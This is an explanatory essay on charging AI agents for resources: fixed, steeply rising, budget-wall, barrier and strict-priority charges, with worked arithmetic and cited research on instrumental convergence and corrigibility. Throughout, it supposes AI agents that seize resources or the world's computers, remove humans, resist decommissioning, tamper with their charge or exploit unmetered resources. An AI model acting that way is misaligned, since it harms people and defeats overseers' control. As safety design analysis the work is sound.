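# Strict-priority and steeply rising resource charges as limits on what an AI acquires

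## Why charge an AI for resources, and why might a fixed price be too weak?

A resource charge is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score according to the resources the agent uses or acquires. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its resources may be computing power, money, energy or access to other systems. Designers hope the charge will lead the agent to do its task without gathering more than the task needs. The simplest version charges the same amount for every unit. To deter acquisition more strongly, designers can make the charge rise steeply with each further unit, or make saving resources strictly more important than the task.

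### Why an agent might gather resources

Money helps with almost any plan, so we can guess that a stranger would find more of it useful without knowing their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea, calling it instrumental convergence. He argued that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, even if they don't value them for their own sake. Standard examples are resources, survival and information.

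Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this holds when stated precisely. The agent in Tarsney's model faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and it assigns each outcome a utility, a number that represents how highly it ranks that outcome. It follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under that strategy. From each position in the tree, the agent can reach a certain set of probability distributions over outcomes. In the stronger of Tarsney's definitions, position A confers more power than position B when A's set surrounds B's, so that from A the agent can match any distribution available from B and also shift the probabilities slightly in any direction. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated utilities will almost surely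 choose A. If a little probability is moved from a worse outcome to a better one in the best distribution available from B, the result is available from A and has a higher expected utility.

Extra money, energy or computing power comes close to surrounding the old options in this way, though Tarsney grants that treating a resource as useful for literally any end takes "quite a bit of idealization". Because A is strictly better, the agent will also give something up, or accept some risk of a bad outcome, to get there. A resource charge therefore has to outweigh the sacrifice the agent is willing to make, and the theorem doesn't specify how large that sacrifice is.

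The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that results of this kind follow too easily, since an ability with no downside is never worth refusing. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit the definition, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others, and the agent's options may then have no ranking by power. For a designer, though, Gallow's objection suggests giving acquisition a downside. Once acquiring resources lowers the agent's score, the richer position no longer includes everything the poorer one offered, because every outcome reachable from it carries the charge. Whether the agent still moves there depends on how large the charge is.

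In a recent criticism, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that "useful for many goals" does not imply "likely to be pursued", and that neither implies pursuit to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were guaranteed, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several values likewise already has reasons to limit what it acquires.

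Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a numerical reward in each. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in every state. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards it leads to, with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are uncertain, the policy's value is the expected value, which is the average of the possible sums weighted by their probabilities. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many shuffles favour each state. If one state opens on to a larger set of futures than another, at least as many shuffles favour the first as favour the second. Shutdown leads only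 back to itself, so fewer shuffles tend to favour it. Based on this result, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with little discounting will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond the theorems, and offers a counterexample to this style of reasoning. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of interconnected states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. The same theorems then favour entering Dreamland. Either capable agents would do so, which gives the danger an easy fix, or they would recognise that all those states are much the same, and counting states would not predict what agents do. Knowing how an agent would behave with its values shuffled also helps little, since it acts on the values it has.

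These are good objections to a forecast of catastrophe, but the case for a resource charge requires only that extra resources raise the score on some tasks and that nothing else in the score counts against taking them. Thorstad might reply that modern systems do weigh other things. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused Thorstad's suggestion of giving every living human tumours for research. This is some evidence that language models interpret instructions sensibly, but a conversational answer about a hypothetical is weak evidence of how a model would act in a long task with real accounts and machines.

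*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* offers a more optimistic reading of instrumental convergence. In a restaurant kitchen, clean plates, empty counter space and money are useful to nearly everybody, so a cook who avoids getting in the way of those few things will avoid obstructing most colleagues, whatever dish each is making. Convergence then gives an agent a short list of things to use sparingly, roughly the list a designer would want to charge for. But this restraint depends on a shared enterprise, and the essay acknowledges that the same chef might happily wrong a taxi driver in another city. A charge is one way to give an agent a reason for restraint when its own goal gives none.

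### Use and acquisition

A charge can apply to the resources an agent uses or to those it acquires. Using resources means consuming them, for example by spending money, burning electricity, or generating tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Acquiring resources means gaining control of them, whether or not the agent consumes them. An agent that rents a thousand processors and leaves them idle has acquired a lot but used almost nothing, while one that works through a large allowance its owner has already granted uses a lot without acquiring anything.

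The arguments about power concern acquisition, since an idle processor or unspent money still widens what an agent can do later. Use is often easier to measure, but a charge on use restrains acquisition only indirectly, by making resources less attractive to use, and it leaves an agent free to hold large reserves in case it needs them.

### Benefit minus charge

The agent chooses the amount of resources r that maximizes B(r) − C(r), where B(r) is the benefit it expects from having r available for its task and C(r) is the charge. B is an expected value, so a 90% chance of success at a task worth 100 points contributes 90 points. One more unit is worth taking whenever it adds more to B than to C.

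Under a linear charge, C(r) = p × r, the marginal charge (the extra charge for one more unit) is always p, whether the agent has nothing or already controls half the world's computers. The agent therefore stops acquiring resources only when the benefit of one more unit falls below p, which may never happen.

Suppose success is worth V points and r units give a success probability of r/(r + 1). One unit then gives even odds, nine units give 90%, and 99 units give 99%. The marginal benefit is V/(r + 1)², and setting it equal to p gives a stopping point of

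r = √(V/p) − 1.

Under a fixed price, an agent acquires more resources as the value of its task rises. At one point per unit, it stops at 9 units for a 100-point task, 99 units for a 10,000-point task, and 999 units for a million-point task. In the million-point case, the last 900 units only raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

A designer could raise the price, but no single price suits both tasks, so the designer has to know beforehand how many points the task is worth. Limiting an agent with the million-point task to 9 units takes a price of 10,000 points per unit. At that price, an agent with the 100-point task acquires nothing, because even the first small amount of resources would cost a hundred times the points it brings in.

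The linear charge does limit r to at most V/p in this example, because the benefit can never exceed V and so the agent will never accept a total charge above V. But this limit is loose when the stakes are high, which is when a designer would most want it tight.

A fixed price is even weaker when the benefit of each further unit does not shrink. If every unit adds the same benefit b, the agent takes nothing when b is below the price p and everything it can reach when b is above p. With increasing returns, the charge can deter an agent that can reach only a few units while failing to restrain one that can reach thousands. For example, if B(r) = r² and p = 10, the net score is −25 at 5 units, zero at 10 and 200 at 20, and it keeps climbing. Marginal benefit equals price at 5 units, where the net score is lowest.

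*All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates extreme increasing returns with a short story. An agent has taken over the whole world except for one townhouse, whose occupant, the last human, holds a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The agent stores its reward in memory, and the land under the house would add room for 300 terabytes to the 900 trillion it already has. Its utility grows exponentially with resources, so the extra memory would multiply its total utility by 2 to the power of 300 billion. By expected value, it should stake everything it owns on any gamble for the house with a chance of success better than 1 in 2 to the power of 300 billion. A fixed price on 300 terabytes would make no difference. Few real tasks have returns this extreme, but milder cases are easy to find. For example, a long computation that yields nothing until it finishes has increasing returns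 up to the moment of completion.

### The street lamp

A rising price is the natural response, and people in the AI safety debate proposed one long ago in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The thread is under one of the interviews that Alexander Kruel published as XiXiDu between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) indexes these interviews.

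The commenters were debating whether narrow goals keep an AI harmless. One described a system that keeps a street corner at a constant level of illumination and might come to treat the daily rising and setting of the Sun as a problem. Another replied that a sensible designer would specify a broad, serviceable range instead of a constant level. Another thought this would still end in human extinction, because people might decommission the lamp or tear up the road, and they use energy that the lamp could need later. On this view, a sufficiently capable lamp would remove them and then secure the rest of the universe against asteroids.

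In response the engineer wrote down a score:

F(light at the detector) − G(resources used).

F is flat across the acceptable band and falls smoothly on either side. It uses readings from several light sensors around the corner, with some allowance for a sensor that breaks or is blocked. It accumulates for only five years, after which the owners expect to review the system. G is convex, so its price per extra unit rises as the total grows. G might rise smoothly or shoot up at some level the designers consider far above reasonable.

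The engineer did not expect this lamp to be perfectly docile. It would still resist being decommissioned too early and still take asteroids into account. But it would stop thinking about a threat once it could find no countermeasure worth the resources, because thinking uses resources too. It might even reject a plan that was certain to work because the plan would use more resources than the remaining years of light were worth.

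Much of this restraint comes from F, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lamp earns one point for each day of good light, so five years are worth about 1,800 points. A one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid ends the lighting then lowers its expected score by at most 0.0018 points, and it will accept no more than that in resource charges for protection. If the lamp could instead collect points for a trillion years, the same chance of losing them all would lower its expected score by about 365 million points, and a planetary defence programme could be worth the charge. The plateau and the five-year term keep the stakes low enough that even a linear charge would restrain the lamp. A convex G matters most when the designers have got F wrong or the task is worth a great deal.

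The exchange also shows that charging an AI for using resources is different from charging it for acquiring them. When pressed on what "resources used" covered, the engineer said it meant everything the lamp directs towards its goal, and used the example of a lamp that makes a fortune on the stock market. Spending the fortune would lower the lamp's score, so it would spend money only when the light was worth the cost. But under that definition, holding the money doesn't lower the score. The engineer also admitted that the lamp has to price resources correctly, and that someone or something might tamper with the pricing.

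The other strong charge, strict priority, puts resource use ahead of the light instead of changing the price. The lamp would compare its options by resources alone and consider the light only to break exact ties.

Either rule could make the lamp behave badly. If the charge for switching on exceeds what the light is worth, the lamp scores best by leaving the street dark. Once F reaches its maximum, the lamp can improve its score only by reducing G, so it might take bizarre steps to save the last fraction of a watt. Another commenter suggested that it might also get rich and buy its own generator to reduce its later charges.

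## Does a steeply rising charge put a ceiling on acquisition?

A convex charge, such as the one the engineer proposed for the street lamp, usually rises enough to outweigh the benefit of acquiring more. The amount at which this happens depends on the stakes, and for some tasks it never happens.

### Where the agent stops

Suppose r units of a resource are worth a·r^α to the agent, and the designers charge c·r^β for them. Here a measures the stakes, c sets the level of the charge, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the value and the charge grow with r. If α is 1, every unit is equally useful. A smaller α means diminishing returns, and a larger one means increasing returns.

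One more unit adds aα·r^(α−1) to the benefit and cβ·r^(β−1) to the charge. Setting these equal and solving for r gives the stopping point:

r* = (aα/(cβ))^(1/(β−α)).

When β is larger than α, the benefit of a further unit is greater than the charge for it at every amount below r* and less than the charge at every amount above r*, so the agent can't do better by jumping to some distant amount.

If the stakes rise a thousandfold, r* grows by a factor of 1,000^(1/(β−α)). With a linear benefit (α = 1), the agent takes 1,000 times as much under a quadratic charge, but only about 2.15 times as much (the ninth root of 1,000) under a tenth-power charge. An exponential charge c·e^(kr) is tighter still at large amounts. The agent stops at ln(a/(ck))/k, provided a exceeds ck, so a thousandfold rise in the stakes adds ln(1,000)/k, or about 6.9/k, units regardless of how much it took before. If k is 0.1,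 which makes the charge for each unit about 10% higher than for the last, the agent takes about 69 more units.

A designer would probably try a quadratic charge first, but it is a weak limit on what an AI acquires. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) studies an election in which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. If all voters think an extra vote is equally likely to sway the result, each buys votes in proportion to how much they care, and only a quadratic price has this property. Proportionality suits an election, where the total should reflect the strength of people's preferences, but it also means that an AI that sees a thousand times as much at stake takes a thousand times as much.

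Diminishing returns help. Take the earlier example, in which r units give a success probability of r/(r + 1), and suppose the designers set each charge so that the agent stops at 9 units on a 100-point task. The agent then stops at roughly these amounts:

| Value of the task | Linear charge | Quadratic charge | Tenth-power charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 9 units | 9 units | 9 units |
| 10,000 points | 99 units | 44 units | 14 units |
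| 1,000,000 points | 999 units | 207 units | 21 units |

Under the tighter limit of 21 units, the agent completes the million-point task about 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% with 999 units, a difference worth about 44,000 points. The designers lose useful work if the task really is that valuable, but very little if the agent has overestimated its value.

Designers also need different information in advance for a steep charge: roughly how much of the resource the task needs, rather than the task's value, as with a linear charge. Doubling the amount acquired multiplies a tenth-power charge by 1,024, and halving it divides the charge by 1,024, so the charge is negligible below some scale and prohibitive above it. The designers mainly have to choose that scale to fit the task's needs.

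They can remove the effect of the stakes entirely by charging a share of the score instead of a number of points. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, grade language models by multiplying accuracy by √(1 − L/L_max), where L is the length of the response in tokens and L_max is a maximum length. The factor falls from 1 to 0, and its slope grows without limit near the maximum. They use it to grade finished models, but the same factor could serve as a charge. With a maximum of 100 units, the agent in the example would maximize

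V × r/(r + 1) × √(1 − r/100).

Since V multiplies the whole expression, the best amount is about 13 units whether the task is worth 100 points or a million. This works only while the score is positive. An agent with a negative score would gain by acquiring more, because the factor would shrink its losses.

### When the benefit outruns the charge

If α is larger than β, the formula for r* gives the worst amount to acquire instead of the best. The agent's score falls until it reaches r* and rises without limit beyond it. A quadratic charge therefore fails to limit acquisition when the benefit is cubic, just as a fixed charge per unit fails when the benefit is quadratic. If the two exponents are equal, the agent takes nothing when a is below c and everything it can reach when a is above c.

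Power over others is one resource that might behave like this. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a paperclip-making AI that can spend resources to become more powerful and then take the holdings of everyone weaker than itself. The AI can take from the weakest person for free, and each conquest provides resources for the next. If the marginal benefit of power always exceeds its marginal cost, the AI continues until it has everything. The cost in this model is what the AI itself spends. Designers could add a charge, but it would have to grow faster than the resources the AI gains from conquest.

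The agent that wanted the last townhouse on Earth is harder to limit. Its utility grows exponentially with memory, so it eventually exceeds any charge that grows as a power of r, even the hundredth power. The agent would stop acquiring memory only if the charge grew exponentially at a higher rate, or faster still.

Most tasks have a limited value, which sets a looser ceiling on acquisition whatever the shape of the benefit. When success is worth V points, a linear charge of p per unit limits the agent to V/p units, and a quadratic charge c·r² limits it to √(V/c). If V grows by a factor of a thousand, so does the linear limit, but the quadratic limit grows only by a factor of about 32, and the limit under a tenth-power charge only about doubles.

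Below the limit, a small rise in the value of a result can still make the amount an agent acquires jump. For example, a computation might need 100 units and yield nothing until it finishes. If the charge for r units is r² points, the charge for 100 units is 10,000. The agent therefore takes nothing if the result is worth 9,900 points, but takes all 100 units if it is worth 10,100.

Lalley and Weyl prove that quadratic voting can produce such jumps. When the average voter favours one side and the outcome switches sharply near a tie, almost everyone buys a tiny number of votes, which shrinks in proportion as the electorate grows. A rare voter with an extreme preference for the losing side does better by buying enough votes to overturn the result alone, and that number doesn't shrink. Two voters with almost identical preferences therefore buy very different numbers of votes if they fall on either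 side of the threshold where overturning the result becomes worthwhile. Similarly, even if a charged agent takes very little on many tasks, it might take far more on a slightly more valuable one.

### A wall at the budget

Designers who know roughly what a task needs can let an agent use resources without penalty up to a budget b and deter it only from exceeding b. The simplest way to do this is a hard limit, such as a quota on a cloud account. With that limit, an agent that receives a reward of a per unit stops at b, however large a is.

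A linear charge of m points for each unit above the budget b stops the agent at b if m exceeds a, the points the agent gains per unit. If m is below a, the charge doesn't stop the agent at all. A quadratic charge M(r − b)² always stops the agent eventually, but only above the budget. Its marginal charge, 2M(r − b), is zero at b, so the agent keeps acquiring until the marginal charge reaches a, which happens a/(2M) units above b.

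Suppose the budget is 100 units and each unit is worth 10 points. The agent stops at exactly 100 under the linear charge with m = 20, and at 105 under the quadratic charge with M = 1. If each unit turns out to be worth 10,000 points, the agent takes everything it can reach under the linear charge but stops at 5,100 under the quadratic one. Designers could use both charges together. The agent would then stop exactly at the budget unless a, the value of each unit, exceeded m, in which case it would overshoot by (a − m)/(2M) units.

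Mathematicians have studied such walls as exact penalty functions since Eremin and Zangwill. A penalty is exact if, with some finite coefficient, it can replace the limit and the solution to the limited problem is still a solution. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for exactness near a given solution. The condition uses the ratio of the improvement in the objective just beyond the limit to the growth of the penalty before any coefficient multiplies it. The penalty is exact exactly when this ratio stays bounded as we approach the limit, and the bound gives the smallest coefficient that works. For the linear wall the ratio is a(r − b)/(r − b), which equals a. For the quadratic wall it is a/(r − b), which grows without bound near the budget, so no finite M is enough. Smooth penalties in general have the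 same problem, because a penalty without a kink at the limit has zero slope there.

This condition is local, so a large overrun can still raise the net score. Suppose the benefit of r units is r² points, the budget is 10 units, and the charge is 25 points for each unit above the budget. At the budget, one more unit adds about 20 points of benefit, so a small overrun lowers the net score. The net score is 100 at 10 units, 94 at 12, 100 again at 15, and 150 at 20. An agent therefore stays within the budget if it can reach only 14 units, but exceeds it if it can reach 20.

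The slope that a linear wall needs depends on the limit's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier, which is the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies shadow prices to AI agents that search a network of linked facts under budgets for tokens, interaction steps and the size of the network they retrieve. The shadow price of tokens is the extra accuracy that one more token of budget would bring. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that, at each step of training, a charge that is zero up to the limit and linear above it has the same best policies as the limit itself, once its slope is at least as large as the largest multiplier. Square and logarithmic penalties need an infinite coefficient to achieve this.

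Designers rarely know the multiplier beforehand, and making the slope very steep to be safe causes problems in training. Zhang and colleagues show that when the algorithm estimates its objective from the previous policy's behaviour, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the slope. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients make updates noisier and policies overly conservative.

Training can instead find the charge per token by adjusting it. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) charges a language model only for tokens above a budget, raising the charge per token when the average response is over budget and lowering it when the average is under. The charge is deliberately capped so that a correct but very long answer never scores below a wrong short one, which leaves the model room to exceed the budget. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average length settled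 near the budget during training. But on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, the model with the 2,000-token budget averaged 3,976 tokens. The budget applied to the average over the training problems, so it was never a ceiling on any one task. Adjusting the charge may also matter less than one would expect when the target is easy to meet. *Leash* (2025) compares a fixed and an adjustable charge with a target of about 4,000 tokens. Nearly all responses ended up meeting the target under both, though they got there faster with the adjustable charge.

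A hard limit avoids the pricing problem because nobody has to estimate what each unit of the resource is worth. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models on several mathematics problems at once with a shared token limit, for example 5,120 tokens for three problems. Tokens within the limit carried no penalty, but a model that used too many on the first problem might have no room to answer the last. After this training, the smaller of their two models used 40% to 63% fewer tokens on single problems, and its accuracy rose on three of five benchmarks and fell on the other two. However, a hard limit allows no exceptions, so an agent one unit short of finishing something very valuable has to stop.

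A barrier charge is close to a hard limit, but the agent still weighs it against the value of acquiring more. The charge rises to infinity as the amount acquired, r, approaches the budget, b. One example is μ·ln(b/(b − r)), where μ sets the charge's strength. If each unit is worth a points, the agent stops at b − μ/a. With b = 100 and μ = 100, it stops at 90 units when each is worth 10 points and at 99.99 when each is worth 10,000. Under power and exponential charges, the stopping point grows without limit as units become more valuable, whereas a barrier charge keeps it below b.

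### Gambles for very large amounts

A linear benefit minus a convex charge is concave in resources, so each further unit adds less to the score than the last. An agent with a concave score prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

Suppose each unit of resources is worth 100 points and the charge for holding r units is r² points. The agent's score, 100r − r², peaks at 2,500 points with 50 units, while 10 units give 900. If the agent can turn down whatever it doesn't want, control of all the world's computers is worth 2,500 points, the same as 50 units. The agent will therefore choose a sure 10 units over any gamble for the world's computers that has less than a 36% chance of success. With no charge, it would give up the sure 10 units for a one-in-a-million chance of anything above 10 million units.

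Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes giving AIs a similar attitude directly, by training them to value each extra dollar less than the last. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. This AI prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of arbitrarily large resources. The idea is that people could then pay even a misaligned AI a small wage not to rebel.

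The protection is weaker when the agent is confident of success. In the example with 100 points per unit, an agent with a 90% chance of seizing the world's computers would go ahead, though it would want only 50 units. Forethought also warns that too much risk aversion makes small, safe thefts attractive. The AI in its example would turn down a 99% chance of stealing $10 for a 51% chance of earning $394, but a much more risk-averse AI would steal the $10. A steep charge could have the same effect, since the charge depends on how much the agent takes and not on whether the agent was entitled to it.

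An agent with strongly increasing returns may still gamble on acquiring a large amount of resources, because the score is concave only where the charge curves upwards more sharply than the benefit does. The curvature that discourages gambling also penalizes unavoidable uncertainty about how many resources an ordinary task will use.

### What the ceiling takes for granted

All these calculations depend on the meter recording every unit. If it records only half of them, an agent with a linear benefit and a quadratic charge takes four times as much as the designers intended. With a tenth-power charge, it takes about 2.2 times as much. No charge curve limits how much the agent acquires of a resource that the meter misses entirely, because the agent is charged nothing for any amount.

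The charge must also apply to the running total. An agent that acquires 10 units a day for 100 days under a charge of r² is charged a million points on the total, but only 10,000 if the total resets daily. The calculations also assume a single agent, because several agents with separate totals would each start at the low end of the curve.

Ethereum, a network of computers on which anyone can pay to run small programs, charges for memory in units called gas. The price rises quadratically to stop attackers from exhausting the network's machines. Cooper and Zhou (2025), in *EIP-7923*, a draft proposal to change the pricing, calculate that one call to a program can use at most about 3 megabytes under a limit of 30 million gas. But a program can call itself repeatedly, and the price starts low again with each call, so using 256 kilobytes per call brings the total to 54 megabytes. Partly because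 this makes the total hard to predict, Cooper and Zhou propose replacing the quadratic price with a flat price for each block of memory and a hard limit of 64 megabytes across all the calls in a transaction. A steeply rising charge meant to restrain an AI could be just as hard to predict.

The agent must also have enough budget to cover the charge. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents whose run ends when their budget is gone, and finds that they behave as if they had limited liability, because they never lose more than the budget. For an agent with 50 points left, a charge of 60 has the same effect as a charge of 60 million. This undermines a barrier charge in particular, since an infinite charge restrains the agent only if the score can fall without limit.

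Finally, the agent must be unable to change the charge. With a linear benefit a·r and a charge c·r², the agent's best score is a²/(4c), so halving c doubles it. If a is a thousand times larger, the gain from halving c is a million times larger. The agent therefore gains most from tampering with the charge on high-stakes tasks, where the designers most need the charge to limit what it acquires.

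## What happens when saving resources strictly outranks the task?

When saving resources strictly outranks the task, the AI considers the task only when choosing between options that use exactly the same amount of resources. No task, however valuable, can then justify acquiring more, whereas under most convex charges a valuable enough task still can. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a lexicographic order because dictionaries similarly compare second letters only when the first letters match.

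Each option has a pair of scores, and (u₁, u₂) ranks above (v₁, v₂) if u₁ > v₁, or if u₁ = v₁ and u₂ > v₂. Saving resources comes first when u₁ is −r, where r is the amount the agent takes, and u₂ is the agent's chance of success at the task.

### Three orderings for one task

In the earlier task, r units give a success probability of r/(r + 1). An agent that compares resource use first takes nothing, even though one unit would raise its chance of success from zero to 50%. Using zero units is better on that first comparison, so the agent never considers success and stays idle whether success is worth 100 points or a million. If every option uses something, as when a chatbot has to give some answer, the agent picks the one that uses the least, perhaps a one-word reply. The task affects the choice only between options that use exactly the same amount, and a precise meter will rarely show two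 options as equal.

When the task comes first, the agent takes everything it can reach, because another unit always improves its chances a little. Going from 999 units to 9,999 raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and under this ordering that gain justifies the 9,000 extra units. Saving resources counts only when success has stopped improving, which does happen in closed problems. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) mentions agents whose first priority is to reach a goal and whose second is to save time. If several routes through a maze are certain to reach the exit, such an agent takes the quickest. But an agent working in the outside world can nearly always find another precaution or check that helps slightly.

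Thresholded priority avoids both extremes by counting the first aim only up to a set level. With resources first and a budget of 9 units, all options that use 9 units or fewer count as equal, so the agent picks the one most likely to succeed and therefore uses the whole budget. A hard limit of 9 units would have the same effect unless every option exceeds the budget. In that case the hard limit rules out every option, while under thresholded priority the agent picks the one that exceeds the budget least.

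Designers can also apply the threshold to the task. If a success probability of s is good enough, the agent takes the smallest amount of resources that achieves it, which is s/(1 − s) units.

| Ranking | Amount taken | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Resources first | 0 units | 0% |
| Task first | everything within reach | as high as possible |
| Resources first, with a budget of 9 units | 9 units | 90% |
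| Task first, 90% is enough | 9 units | 90% |
| Task first, 99.9% is enough | 999 units | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, the threshold determines how much the agent takes, so the designer has to choose it well. Setting a budget, like setting a steep convex charge, requires knowing roughly how much the task needs. A threshold on success needs more care, because raising it from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the amount by 111. If the agent can't reach the threshold, it behaves as though there were none. For example, with only 500 units available, its chance of success is at most 99.8%, so an agent with a 99.9% threshold takes all 500.

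Setting the threshold relative to the best available option avoids that last problem. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 planning algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues that allows each aim this kind of slack, though the designer still has to choose how much. If the agent may fall one percentage point short of the best it could do, it takes about 82 units when 500 are within reach.

### Why a single score can't express strict priority

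Training normally uses a single number as the reward, but the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no single score can represent a strict ranking of one continuous quantity over another.

Suppose x and y can each be any number from 0 to 1, x takes priority, and some score f(x, y) reproduces the ranking. For each x, f(x, 1) is higher than f(x, 0), so there is a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because when x is smaller than x′, even (x, 1) ranks below (x′, 0). Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each x would have its own fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score exists.

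The difficulty disappears if the first aim moves in whole steps. When an agent uses whole tokens and success is worth between 0 and 1 point, the score

success − 2 × tokens

puts resources strictly first, since a token costs more than success could ever repay. But if the agent compares average token use across possible outcomes, the averages can differ by a thousandth of a token or less, and a large enough gain in success outweighs a difference that small.

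Shakerinava and colleagues trace the problem to one assumption in the standard theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes the expected value of a single utility if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, A could be finishing the task with no resources, B failing with no resources, and C finishing with one unit. An agent that puts saving resources first ranks them in that order. Any chance of C raises expected resource use above zero, which makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble is A, which is better than B. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

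In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that meets the other three conditions still maximizes expected utility, but its utility may be a list of numbers that it compares in order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that make many decisions in a row. They add the condition that past events don't change the agent's preferences about what comes next, and prove that the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ must then have the form

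u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a list of rewards for the event, and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers that converts future value into present value. If e ends the run, Γ(e) is zero. The entries of Γ that would let a lower-priority total affect a higher-priority one are zero, so an agent that ranks resources first can't make up for extra resource use with task reward, however long the run.

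They also prove that, under strict priority with finitely many states and suitable discounting, a fixed rule that picks one action in each state is optimal from every starting point, so the agent never needs to randomize. The same is true of ordinary agents with a single reward, but an agent with a limit on its average use may need to randomize. For example, if an agent may use 50 tokens per question on average, and each question takes 0 tokens to skip or 100 to answer, its best policy is to answer half the questions, chosen at random.

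### Learning a strict ranking

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe two ways to train such agents. In the first, the agent separately estimates each reward's long-run total for every action. It discards actions whose estimate for the first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, repeats this for the second reward among the remaining actions, and picks at random from what is left. The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates contain errors, and if the agent required exact ties, tiny errors in the first reward's estimates would decide almost every choice.

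The agent learns the true lexicographic policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions (presumably the smallest nonzero difference, since the second reward matters only when actions tie on the first). Designers generally can't know that difference beforehand. For any τ, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where the agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01 units of resources, an agent that puts resources first could use one unit more than the minimum. The tolerance is in effect a small threshold at each decision, and the shortfalls it permits add up over a long task.

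The second method trains the policy directly, improving the second reward while keeping the first within a tolerance of the best level reached so far. Adjustable multipliers enforce this, much like the adjustable charge per token in *LACONIC*. Each update follows a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that are adjusted during training. Skalse and colleagues point out that designers don't have to know in advance how safe, or in this case how frugal, an agent can be, which they would need to know to set a limit.

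In one of their experiments, agents had to reach a goal on a large grid, but avoiding unsafe squares took priority. A random push moved them 10% of the time. An agent trained by the first method was the safest tested but earned no reward, much like the idle agent in the example above. Two agents trained by the second method were about as safe as most of the others and earned the most reward. So the same ordering can produce quite different behaviour, depending on how an agent learns it.

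In a harder experiment with a car at a busy junction, none of the methods reduced collisions much below a random driver's, but the agents still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. The same behavior would be less welcome with a resource charge, because an agent that failed to learn to save resources would still pursue the task.

### Imitating strict priority with large weights

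A designer who wants to keep a single reward can give the first aim a very large weight. The most developed proposal of this kind is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's basic model, an assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or turn itself off.

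The assistant has five scores, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference is +1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts or turns itself off.
2. Switch access falls below zero if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact runs from 0 down to −1, depending on how far its action changes a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact, compared with doing nothing at that step.
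5. Task value lies between −B and B.

The agent maximizes the sum of these scores multiplied by their weights, α₁ to α₅. Low impact is broader than a resource charge, but the same arithmetic would apply if a meter of acquired resources took its place. The condition that puts impact ahead of the task is

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) × α₅,

where |c_min| is the smallest impact that incurs a penalty. The task score can improve by at most 2B, from −B to B, so this condition makes even the smallest penalty larger than the greatest possible gain. If B is 1 and the smallest penalized impact is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. If the smallest penalized impact is 0.000001, the ratio must exceed two million.

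Two further conditions protect deference and truthfulness. With B = 1 and a smallest impact of 0.01, weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy with such weights always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no penalized impact. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task.

A large weight is still a linear charge, and it limits impact to V/p, as described earlier. If the charge is 200 points per unit of impact and the agent can gain at most 2 points, it never accepts an impact above 0.01, the smallest amount the meter can record.

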